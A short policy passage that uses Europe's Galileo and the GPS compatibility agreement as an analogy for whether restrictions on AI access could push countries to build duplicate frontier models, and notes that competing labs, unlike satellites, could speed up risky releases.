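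Satellite navigation gives some support to both sides. Europe spent more than €10 billion on its Galileo system, partly because the United States might deny it the GPS signal. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that unexplained restrictions on AI could lead to the same costly duplication. But in 2004 the United States and the European Union agreed to make their signals compatible, and ordinary phones now use both. AI differs because a second group of frontier labs could push the first to release models sooner, whereas a second set of navigation satellites does not make the first more dangerous. The objection is therefore serious for countries that want their own frontier model, and much weaker for those that only want a backup.
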